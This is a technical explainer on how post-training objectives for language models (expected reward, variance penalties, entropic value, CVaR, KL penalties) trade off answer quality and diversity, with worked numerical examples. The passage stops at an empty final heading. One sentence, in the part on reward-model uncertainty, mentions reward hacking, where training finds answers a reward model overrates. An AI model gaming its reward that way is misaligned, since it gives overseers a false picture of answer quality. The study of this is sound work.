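# Variance aversion in language model training and its cost to answer quality

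## What does it mean to train a language model against variance?

Variance aversion in language model training is a preference for answers that earn a predictable reward, even when answers with less predictable rewards would earn more on average. A language model is a program that continues text; ChatGPT and Claude are built around such models. Developers first train the model to predict very large amounts of text (pretraining), then train it to give useful answers (post-training). Much of post-training consists of scoring the model's answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Several parts of this process favour predictable answers or narrow the range of answers the model gives. Whether intended or a side effect, this can make answers worse.

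### Policies and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For any prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y, which researchers write as π(y | x) and call a policy. The same prompt can produce different answers, and training changes the policy by moving probability from some answers to others.

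To know which way to move it, the trainer needs a score. The reward is a single number attached to an answer, higher for better answers. For a poem or a piece of advice no exact check exists, so developers have to learn the score from people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices. The fit assumes that

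P(a person prefers answer i to answer j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))),

where r_i and r_j are the two rewards. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, because only differences enter the formula. Training a policy on such a learned reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

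Mathematics and code allow a simpler method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a checking function replaces the reward model. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) defines the RLVR reward as 1 if the final answer matches the known correct one and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can be a set of tests that the program must pass.

RLHF and RLVR share one objective, which is to maximize expected reward:

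J(π) = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from the training prompts and y drawn from π(y | x).

RLHF trains a model to maximize its average reward over all the prompts it might be given and the answers it might sample. It usually also subtracts a penalty, called the KL penalty, for drifting away from the starting model. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training against worst cases, points out that GRPO also targets the mean. GRPO is a widely used training method that scores each sampled answer against others sampled for the same prompt.

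### A steady answer and a gamble

Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in two ways. The steady strategy is a cautious textbook reply that always scores 6. The gamble is a more ambitious reply that scores 10 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3. The gamble's mean is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3. Its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is 0.7 × 2.7² + 0.3 × 6.3², or about 17. The steady strategy has zero variance.

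A risk-neutral trainer, one who looks only at the mean, picks the gamble. If the policy gambles with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 1.3p, so training pushes p towards 1. Three users in ten then get an answer that scores 1, but the mean is still higher than without the gamble because the other seven get answers that score 10.

That is a serious defect in some applications. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a developer limits only the expected harmfulness of a model's answers during safety training, very safe answers can offset harmful ones, and the rare severe failures remain. A trainer who wants fewer answers that score one, and accepts fewer that score ten, has to change the objective.

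### Five quantities called variance

The word "variance" covers at least five quantities in this literature, and a method that lowers one of them may leave the rest alone.

Variance aversion in the strict sense concerns the spread of reward across repeated answers to one prompt, which is large for the gamble. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this spread as the variance of r(x, y) when the prompt x is fixed and y comes from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn answers. For the gamble, two draws differ with probability 0.42 and the squared difference is then 81, so half the average is 17 again. The variance depends on the policy as much as on the reward, so one reward model can produce a large spread for one language model and almost none for another. Doubling every reward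 quadruples the variance, so comparisons between reward models need a common scale.

Reward also varies across prompts, simply because some prompts are harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two for test scores with the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within a question + variance of the questions' average scores.

Two models can both score 50% on a test marked right or wrong but differ in where their variance comes from. Model A gets each question right half the time, while Model B always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. The score for a single answer to a random question has a variance of 0.25 for both models, but all of it lies within questions for Model A and between questions for Model B. Only Model A can be right one time and wrong the next on the same question. Real models show both kinds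 of variance. When Wang compared pairs of models question by question across many tests, the noise from resampling answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

A different kind of variance arises when reward models give the same answer different scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which eight of ten reward models rate a suspect answer highly and two flag it as bad. This variance measures uncertainty about how good the answer is. It would remain if the policy gave the same answer every time, and better preference data could shrink it without any change in the policy. It matters because of reward hacking, in which training finds answers that the reward model overrates. An ordinary reward model returns a single score with no margin of error, so measuring this uncertainty requires several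 reward models or one that outputs a distribution.

One answer can also receive several scores for different qualities. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, trained models on medical questions with a separate reward for each criterion in a marking scheme. They studied what happens when the trainer averages these rewards, which lets a strong score on one criterion make up for a failure on another. A 7-billion-parameter baseline trained this way reached 43.1% on communication quality and 12.3% on completeness. Their remedy, which they describe as risk-sensitive, penalizes variance "across objectives, not across rollouts" (a rollout is one sampled answer). A model can give the same answer every time and still score unevenly across the criteria.

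The remaining quantity is noise in the gradient, probably the most common meaning of "variance" in papers on reinforcement learning. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises expected reward fastest. Trainers can't compute it exactly, because that would mean averaging over every possible answer. They estimate it from a small sample of answers, often 16 or fewer per prompt according to *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The estimate therefore varies from batch to batch, which can make training unstable.

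The standard cure is to subtract a baseline b, such as the average reward for the prompt, before using each reward. Each sampled answer then contributes

(r(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x),

where the second factor is the direction that makes that answer more probable. Consider a policy that always takes the gamble. Without a baseline, its rewards of 10 and 1 are both positive, so every sampled answer gets a push upwards, good or bad, and only over many samples does the stronger push on the tens win out. With b = 7.3 the contributions carry weights of +2.7 and −6.3, and each sample points the right way by itself.

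Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient. Probabilities must sum to 1, so ∇ log π(y | x) averages to zero over the policy's own answers, and so does the baseline times that gradient, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the particular answer it is compared with. Zeng and colleagues use a baseline that blends the prompt's own average with the average of the whole batch, giving the batch more weight when prompts have similar means or when the samples for each prompt are noisy. Their gradient estimate varies less and is still correct on average. The objective is still expected reward, so training still favors the gamble over the steady strategy, but with less noise in the updates.

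In its original form, GRPO also divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. This gives prompts whose sampled answers scored nearly alike more weight than they would have under plain expected reward. Zeng and colleagues cite findings that this division biases the objective without improving results, and they leave it out of their main experiments. The bias shifts weight between prompts but does not penalize unpredictable answers.

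Training also depends on the spread of rewards. Razin and colleagues prove that when a reward model barely separates the answers a policy is likely to give, expected reward rises very slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks those answers. The time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. The proof assumes exact gradients, but their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained from samples as usual, agreed with it. In RLVR, a problem that the model always or never solves has no reward variance and so gives no gradient. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. The steady strategy has the same drawback, because a policy that has settled on it receives only sixes, and its samples give no evidence that an average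 of 7.3 is possible.

### Varied answers with equal scores, similar answers with unequal ones

Variance of reward is different from output diversity, which is how much repeated answers to one prompt differ in wording, meaning or method. Reward variance can be zero even when diversity is high, because very different answers can all receive the same reward.

If a model writes ten stories about a lighthouse, each with a different plot, and each earns a reward of 7, the stories are diverse but the variance of reward is zero. A penalty on that variance would also be zero. But maximizing expected reward doesn't preserve the diversity either, because a policy that produced only one of the ten stories would score just as well.

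Ties like this are common in open-ended writing, at least as people judge it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 31,250 human annotations of answers to open-ended prompts, with 25 annotators for each answer or pair. Reward models and language models acting as judges often failed to match the human ratings when answers were of similar overall quality but individual tastes differed. A reward model may therefore score the ten stories differently even if readers as a group have no preference among them. If it gives one plot 7.2 and the rest 7.0, maximizing expected reward favours that plot.

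Researchers often measure diversity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A later re-examination, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), supported the original measurements of how much a single model repeats itself, but left open whether distance between embeddings measures the creativity people value.

Rewards can also vary widely when the answers hardly differ. For example, two proofs may be identical except that one of them, halfway through, divides by a quantity that could be zero. Under the marking rules of *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a fatal error makes a proof invalid whatever comes after it. In Hard2Verify, a collection of 200 AI-written proofs used for testing in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a proof counts as correct only if every step is correct. If a model writes each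 version half the time, its reward has a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for a reward of 0 or 1. Repairing the faulty step removes this variance and raises the average reward without making the answers less varied.

We therefore cannot tell whether training penalized variance just by checking whether the range of answers narrowed.

### Open and hidden costs

Choosing the steady strategy over the gamble lowers the average from 7.3 to 6, which anyone tracking the average can see. Training against variance can also cause a loss that the average score of single answers does not show. Models A and B both score 50% with one attempt per question. With ten independent attempts, Model A produces at least one correct answer 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰), while Model B stays at 50%. Researchers call this measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct; pass@1 is ordinary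 accuracy. Training that turned Model A into Model B would leave pass@1 unchanged but remove most of the benefit of trying again. In the example of the ten stories, a policy that collapses onto one plot likewise keeps its average reward but becomes useless to a writer who wanted ten ideas.

Four parts of post-training may impose penalties of either kind. Risk-sensitive objectives replace the mean reward with a quantity that gives bad outcomes extra weight, so they can directly affect the spread of reward across answers. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of the reference model, the model from which reinforcement learning starts. Penalties for reward-model uncertainty lower an answer's reward when estimates of that reward disagree. Conservative policy updates limit how far the probabilities can move in one round of training, usually by ignoring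 updates that would push a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction.

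## How do risk-sensitive objectives weigh good and bad outcomes?

A risk-sensitive objective replaces the average reward with another summary of the rewards a policy might earn on a prompt. The three main summaries are the mean minus a multiple of the variance, the entropic value, and conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the formulas below, E and Var are the mean and variance over repeated answers to one prompt, and training averages the result over prompts.

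### Mean minus variance

The simplest objective subtracts λ times the variance from the mean:

E[r] − λ Var[r], with λ ≥ 0.

Penalizing variance goes back to finance. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected the rule that investors should maximize expected return, because under that rule a diversified portfolio is never better than all undiversified ones. He proposed treating variance as undesirable, so that investors choose among portfolios with the least variance for a given expected return. The weight on variance, λ, is the amount of expected return an investor would give up to remove one unit of variance.

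The steady strategy scores 6 at every λ, and the gamble scores 7.3 − 17.01λ. The steady strategy therefore scores higher when λ exceeds 1.3/17.01, or about 0.076.

A variance penalty gives a language model no reason to mix its strategies, although it leads investors to diversify. An investor who puts half the money in each of two assets holds both at once. If the two strategies were assets, that portfolio would have a mean of 6.65 and a variance of 17.01/4, or about 4.3. A language model that picks each strategy half the time has the same mean, but its variance is about 8.9 because each user gets only one answer. The variance-penalized objective is a convex function of the probability of gambling, so it is always highest for a policy that either always gambles or never does.

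A variance penalty also penalizes unusually good outcomes. Suppose a third strategy scores 6 nine times in ten and 10 the rest of the time. It is never worse than the steady strategy and sometimes much better. But its mean is 6.4 and its variance is 1.44, so at λ = 0.3 it is worth about 5.97, less than the steady strategy's 6. With pass/fail rewards, the penalty can even favor certain failure over occasional success. A model that solves a problem with probability p has a penalized value of p − λp(1 − p). At λ = 2, solving the problem 20% of the time is worth −0.12 and never solving it is worth 0, so training with that penalty would push the model towards never solving it.

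Variance also doesn't show whether the rare outcomes fall above or below the mean. A strategy that scores 4.6 with probability 0.7 and 13.6 with probability 0.3 is the mirror image of the gamble. It has rare successes where the gamble has rare failures, but the mean and variance are the same, so no choice of λ can separate the two. Markowitz recognized this limit, noting that an investor who looks only at mean and variance will never accept a fair bet, and that a taste for gambling might depend on the third moment, which measures lopsidedness. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, cite earlier work finding that mean-variance measures underestimate rare catastrophes.

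### The entropic value

The entropic value passes each reward through an exponential before averaging:

V_ρ = (1/ρ) log E[exp(ρr)].

When ρ is negative, exp(ρr) is largest for the lowest rewards, so they dominate the average. Taking the logarithm and dividing by ρ converts the result back into units of reward. V_ρ is then a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed reward that a person with this attitude to risk would accept in place of the uncertain one. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) applied this idea to problems with a sequence of decisions and showed how to find the policy with the highest certainty equivalent.

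For small ρ, the entropic value is close to a variance penalty. Expanding the exponential gives

E[exp(ρr)] ≈ 1 + ρE[r] + (ρ²/2) E[r²].

Since log(1 + u) ≈ u − u²/2, the logarithm is approximately ρE[r] + (ρ²/2)(E[r²] − E[r]²). Dividing by ρ leaves

V_ρ ≈ E[r] + (ρ/2) Var[r].

A negative ρ thus acts roughly like a variance penalty with λ = −ρ/2. Under this approximation, the steady strategy overtakes the gamble at ρ = −0.153, whereas the exact formula gives about −0.137. The difference comes mostly from the next term in the expansion, (ρ²/6) times the third central moment, which is negative for the gamble because its large deviations from the mean are mostly below it. The entropic value therefore differs between the gamble and its mirror image. Improving some of a strategy's outcomes while leaving the rest unchanged also never lowers its entropic value.

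Its weakness is that the effect of a given ρ depends on the scale of the reward. If a developer doubles every reward, the crossover moves from −0.137 to about −0.069, so a setting of −0.1 that used to favour the gamble now favours the steady strategy. The crossover for λ also halves, from 0.076 to 0.038. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither crossover.

V_ρ tends to the mean reward as ρ approaches 0, to the highest possible reward as ρ goes to plus infinity, and to the lowest as ρ goes to minus infinity (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*). The last limit is the minimax criterion, which judges a policy only by its worst case. Under this criterion the gamble is worth 1, and would still be worth 1 if the probability of the bad outcome were one in a million. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*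 (Heger, 1994) gives a counterpart of Q-learning for this criterion, an algorithm that minimizes the worst-case total cost.

### Conditional value at risk

CVaR lies between the worst case and the mean. At level α, it is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst 30% of the gamble's outcomes all score 1, so its CVaR is 1 for any α up to 0.3. For larger α, the tail also includes some tens:

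CVaR_α = [0.3 × 1 + (α − 0.3) × 10] / α = 10 − 2.7/α.

The riskier strategy has a CVaR of 4.6 at α = 0.5, which rises to its mean, 7.3, at α = 1. The steady strategy has a CVaR of 6 at every level, so it has the higher CVaR when α is below 0.675.

Textbooks often define CVaR as the average of all rewards at or below the α-quantile, the score that marks off the worst fraction α. That works for continuous rewards but fails when many answers share a score. At α = 0.5 the gamble's quantile is 10, and the average of everything at or below 10 is 7.3 instead of 4.6. A second formula avoids the problem:

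CVaR_α = max over t of { t − (1/α) E[max(t − r, 0)] }.

*Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) used a formula of this kind to compute the quantile and optimize CVaR at the same time. The formula penalizes every shortfall below a threshold t. At α = 0.5, setting t = 1 gives the gamble a value of 1, t = 6 gives 3, and t = 10 gives the maximum, 4.6. For a fixed t, maximizing this expression over policies is the same as maximizing E[min(r, t)], the average reward when each reward is capped at t, so CVaR training is standard training with a cap that moves as the policy changes.

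The cap is also the main flaw, because improvements above it have no effect. At α = 0.3, the gamble would still be worth 1 if its good outcome scored 2 or 100 instead of 10. With pass/fail rewards, the CVaR of a model with accuracy p is 0 until p exceeds 1 − α. At α = 0.1, a model that solves a problem 89% of the time has a CVaR of 0, the same as a model that never solves it.

CVaR has better formal properties than the other two objectives. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have and called the measures that have them coherent. In terms of rewards, the properties are as follows:

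- A strategy that never scores lower than another must not have a lower value.
- Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the value.
- Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies the value by that number.
- The value of a sum of two rewards is at least the sum of their separate values.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) notes that CVaR is coherent. The variance penalty fails the first test, as the strategy with occasional tens showed, and the variance penalty and the entropic value both fail the third. CVaR's crossover at α = 0.675 does not change when a developer rescales the reward.

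These objectives disagree only when the model has imperfect control over its results. If one answer has the highest reward and the model can produce it every time, doing so maximizes the mean with no variance, so every objective here selects it. The model faces a choice between the steady strategy and the gamble because it cannot predict whether an ambitious reply will score 10 or 1.

### What each objective does to the gradient

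To train with one of these objectives, a developer needs its gradient. For the entropic value, the derivation takes two steps. The gradient of E[exp(ρr)] is E[exp(ρr) ∇ log π], by the same identity that gives the ordinary policy gradient. The chain rule then divides by ρ and by E[exp(ρr)]. Subtracting 1/ρ as a baseline changes nothing on average, so each answer gets the weight

(1/ρ) × (exp(ρr) / E[exp(ρr)] − 1).

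Jiang and colleagues derive this formula and estimate the expectation in the denominator from the answers sampled for the prompt. The rest of the training code can stay as it is.

For CVaR, the threshold t is already at its best value, so a small change in t has no first-order effect and only the policy's probabilities matter. Differentiating the capped form gives each answer the weight

(1/α) × (r − t) if r is below t, and 0 otherwise.

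Tamar and colleagues derived this gradient for continuous rewards, where t is the α-quantile. They warn that applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst answers without subtracting t can produce an arbitrarily large error. For example, when the rewards are positive, omitting t makes the worst answers more likely.

Consider a policy that gambles half the time. It scores 10 with probability 0.35, 6 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.15. Its answers get these weights:

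| Score of the answer | Mean reward | Entropic value, ρ = −0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +3.35 | +2.89 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.65 | +0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | −5.65 | −7.76 | −10 |

Training on the mean makes a steady answer less likely because it scores below average. Training on the entropic value makes it slightly more likely and gives failures more weight. Under CVaR, only the failures have any effect. Subtracting a further baseline from all the CVaR weights would give answers scoring 10 and 6 equal positive weights, but the gradient would still not favor a 10 over a 6.

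With pass/fail rewards, the entropic value always rises with accuracy, so on a single prompt it ranks policies in the same order as the mean. Across prompts, it changes how much each one contributes. Differentiating V_ρ with respect to accuracy shows that at ρ = −2, a small gain on a problem the model solves 90% of the time counts about four times as much as the same gain on one it solves 10% of the time. At ρ = +2 the ratio is reversed. Risk-averse training of this kind therefore favors making nearly reliable answers fully reliable over making progress on hard problems.

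### Why tail objectives need more samples

The zeros in the CVaR column mean that most of the sampled answers are wasted. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the standard method, which samples N attempts and updates the policy only on the αN worst. With 16 answers per prompt and α = 0.1, αN is 1.6. Under the procedure of Tamar and colleagues, the second-worst answer then sets the threshold and gets a weight of zero, so at most one of the 16 answers affects the update. Getting 16 answers into the tail would take 160 samples.

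The gradient estimate is also biased, because the trainer estimates the threshold from the same small sample. Tamar and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. They reduce the noise with importance sampling, which draws more of the bad outcomes and then corrects for the oversampling. Liu and colleagues, working with language models, instead train a small network to predict the threshold for each prompt.

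Luo and Delage list two other problems. The first, which earlier researchers named "blindness to success", is that a policy trained only on its worst attempts never learns from its good ones. The second is that the gradient can vanish. If every attempt in the tail has the same score, that score is the threshold and all the weights are zero. With pass/fail rewards and α = 0.1, this happens on every problem that the model fails more than 10% of the time, which includes most of the problems worth training on. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α, and quantiles can be improved with a method that learns from every attempt, so Luo and Delage add that method as a second training signal.

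CVaR also amplifies feedback errors in the tail. It is equivalent to an average in which some outcomes count up to 1/α times as much as usual, so at α = 0.1 a mistaken reward on a bad answer can have ten times its normal influence. Ni and Lai bound the regret, or total shortfall from the best policy over K rounds, when learning from human comparisons, some of which an adversary has flipped. In a simplified setting with linear rewards, the main term of the bound grows in proportion to √(K/α), and the term for flipped comparisons grows in proportion to 1/α. Even if no comparisons were flipped, a trainer would need about ten times as many rounds at α = 0.1 as with the plain mean to guarantee the same shortfall per round.

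The entropic value uses every sample, but in practice it can depend on very few. At ρ = −2, an answer that scores 1 carries about 66 million times the exponential weight of one that scores 10. A batch with no failures therefore gives almost no information about the true objective, and a single failure can dominate its batch's estimate. Granados and Pacheco, in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, report that existing policy gradient methods for this objective have high variance and are numerically unstable.

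### Plans that a risk-averse decision maker will not keep

In a task with several steps, a plan that maximizes expected reward at the start remains the best plan at every later point. Variance penalties and CVaR do not guarantee this, and economists call such preferences time-inconsistent.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give a two-step example. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the second step, the decision maker chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing 1 after a first reward of 0, and 0 after a first reward of 1, guarantees a total of 1. If the objective is the mean minus λ times the variance, the second plan scores higher when λ is greater than 2, even though it requires the decision maker to give up a reward of 1 whenever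 the first step goes well. Once the first step is over, no uncertainty remains, so a decision maker who reconsiders will choose 1.

CVaR can reverse a choice in the same way. Suppose a model first drafts an outline, which is poor half the time and leads to a score of 0. After a good outline, the model can choose the steady strategy or the gamble. At α = 0.8, judged from the start, the worst 80% of outcomes include all those with poor outlines and the worst 60% of those with good ones. The steady strategy gives a CVaR of 2.25 and the gamble gives about 2.06, so the initial plan should be to use the steady strategy. But if the model applies α = 0.8 again after a good outline, the gamble's CVaR is 10 − 2.7/0.8, or about 6.6, and the model will choose it. To follow the initial plan, the model would have to switch to α = 0.6 after a good outline, which is below the crossover of 0.675.

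This makes such objectives hard to optimize step by step. Dynamic programming, the usual method for optimizing the mean, works backwards from the last step and finds the best action at each point without regard to what came before. According to *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024), choosing the action with the best CVaR at every step can fail to find either the best plan judged from the start or the best plan for a decision maker who re-evaluates the risk at each step.

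Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem is NP-hard for variance, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless a large class of problems believed to be intractable can be solved efficiently. Their proof uses a process that stops immediately with a reward of 0 half the time. Otherwise, it runs through a list of whole numbers, and the decision maker must add each one to the reward or subtract it. The variance can be zero only if the signed numbers sum to zero, so finding a zero-variance policy means splitting the list into two groups with equal sums, a well-known NP-hard problem. The 2025 paper *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* still described the general problem as lacking an efficient method.

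One remedy is to keep track of the reward earned so far and let the policy depend on it. Ni and Lai do this for CVaR by starting with a threshold and subtracting each reward as it arrives, which makes dynamic programming work again. This makes the problem larger, because the policy now needs an action for every combination of situation and running total. Another approach builds caution into the learning process itself. Many algorithms learn from temporal differences, the gaps between a prediction of reward and the revised prediction one step later, and a trainer can give downward revisions more weight than upward ones.

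The entropic value needs no such correction when the objective is the total reward. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so a reward of 1 already earned multiplies the expected exponential of every remaining option by exp(ρ) and leaves their order unchanged. A decision maker with a fixed ρ therefore has no reason to give up a point of reward after a lucky start.

Language model training avoids part of the difficulty by treating a whole answer as one action with one reward, so the gradients above apply directly. Because the model conditions each token on everything it has written, it can learn to take fewer risks after a good outline. Time inconsistency matters in practice when a developer scores partial answers, or trains a model on long tasks by estimating the value of each step.

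## Does the penalty for leaving the reference model make answers predictable?

The KL penalty does not penalize variance in reward, and it usually preserves more variety than training on reward alone. But when the penalty is weak, as is common in practice, tiny differences in reward can determine which answers the model still gives. The penalty also preserves any imbalance already in the reference model.

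### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the penalized objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Here π_ref is the reference model, and the subscript on E shows which policy's answers are averaged. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If a policy drops half of the reference model's answers (by probability) and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.069 points of reward.

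To find the best policy, put both terms under one average:

J(π) = −β E_π[log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β].

Now define a new policy G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)] is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Then log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β equals log G(y) + log Z, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ G).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is G, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and normalizes the result. The same formula appears in statistical physics and control theory, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

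The best achievable penalized value is β log E_ref[exp(r/β)], which is the entropic value with ρ = 1/β, computed on the reference model's answers. Since ρ is positive, this is the risk-seeking case, and the value rises with the spread of reward. Suppose one reference model always scores 6 and another scores 4 or 8 with equal probability. Both average 6, but at β = 2 the best penalized value is 6 for the first and about 6.87 for the second. The second is higher because training can move probability from answers that score 4 to answers that score 8, while the first model's answers all score the same. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) notes that a trainer can estimate this value before training by sampling from the reference model.

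A KL term produces risk aversion only when an opponent chooses the distribution. *DARC* (2026) considers the worst case over distributions of reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original one, and obtains the entropic value with a negative ρ. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) states that the best case over distributions is risk-seeking and the worst case is risk-averse. In ordinary training with a KL penalty, the trainer picks the best distribution.

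This doesn't mean that the trained model seeks out gambles. The formula for G assumes that the policy can raise the probability of good answers without also raising that of bad ones, but in the choice between the steady strategy and the gamble, the model controls only p, how often it gambles. If the reference model gambles half the time, the objective is 6 + 1.3p minus β times the divergence between p and one half. At β = 1 the best policy gambles 79% of the time. It would do the same if the gamble always scored 7.3, because the objective doesn't include the gamble's variance of 17.

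### Small gaps in reward, large gaps in probability

The normalizing constant cancels when we compare two answers under the best policy:

G(y₁)/G(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Suppose the reference model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72. The best policy then depends on β as follows:

| β | First answer (0.70) | Second answer (0.70) | Third answer (0.72) | Mean reward |
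|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.702 |
| 0.1 | 58.7% | 29.4% | 11.9% | 0.702 |
| 0.01 | 36.6% | 18.3% | 45.1% | 0.709 |
| 0.001 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 0.720 |

At β = 0.001, the first two answers together have a probability of about two in 100 million. Removing them raises the mean reward by 0.018. If the rewards come from a reward model fitted to human choices, a lead of 0.02 means that people prefer the third answer 50.5% of the time. In that case, the best policy loses nearly all its variety for a very slight gain in preference. Little of this loss has to do with the variance of reward, which was only 0.000036 in the reference model.

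The probabilities of the first two answers stay at a ratio of 2 to 1 for every β. Their rewards are equal, so the exponential factor is 1 and only the reference model's ratio remains.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive both effects in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that the objective itself often leads to lost diversity, even with perfect optimization. When two answers are equally likely under the reference model and β = 0.001, which they give as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. With an entropy bonus, which directly rewards an even spread of probability, the ratio grows exponentially with the reward gap in the same way.

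In RLVR the second effect matters more, because every correct answer earns a reward of 1. The best policy then multiplies the reference model's probability of each correct answer by the same factor. A correct method that the reference model uses one time in a thousand stays rare among the correct answers, and lowering β doesn't help. The policy loses no variety among correct answers, because it keeps the reference model's proportions, which expected reward alone gives no reason to do. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as collapse, since they want all high-reward answers to be likely.

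Their first experiment shows more narrowing than this theory predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random number that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already produced more often. The best policy would have kept the starting model's ratio of ones to twos, so unless that ratio was already extreme, something in training narrowed the outputs further.

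### Why reversing the divergence is not a simple cure

The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own answers. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers instead. If a policy drops the third answer and keeps the first two at 2 to 1, the reverse divergence is only log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, while the forward divergence is infinite. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering", where a mode is a cluster of likely answers.

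That description fits cases where the model is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues note that a flexible model can match a two-peaked target with either divergence, so what matters is the target. With a forward KL penalty, the target is

G_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the three answers, this gives the third one 12% at β = 0.1, 59% at β = 0.01 and 96% at β = 0.001. Forward KL does keep far more of the first two answers at the weakest setting, about 4.5% in total. But at β = 0.01 it concentrates more than reverse KL does, and the first two answers remain at 2 to 1 throughout.

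### Changing the reward instead

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction to the reward, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The trainer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor z the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

and answers below the threshold keep their original reward. With a threshold of 0.70 and β = 0.1, the first of the three answers is the anchor and keeps its 0.70. The second now earns 0.70 + 0.1 × log 2, or 0.77, and the third earns 0.70 + 0.1 × log 6, or 0.88. These bonuses exactly offset the reference model's preferences, so the best policy gives each answer one third. The price is that MARA ignores differences in quality above the threshold.

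In the task with ones and twos, many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format. The results on open-ended questions are weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a learned reward, then scored its answers with a different reward model. MARA with forward KL scored 1.60 and GRPO scored 1.32, with standard errors of about 0.1. MARA with forward KL also gave 4.62 functionally distinct answers per prompt, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA with reverse KL gave only 4.14. Neither version of MARA improved on GRPO in diversity measured by embeddings, and both remained less diverse than the starting model on that measure.

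They also applied MARA to a model that designs drug molecules, where the goal is to find many different high-scoring molecules within a fixed number of evaluations. With MARA, the model found about 4% more at the lower of two score thresholds and 11–12% more at the higher one. Several of these gains are smaller than, or close to, the standard deviation across five runs.

### Is expected reward itself the cause?

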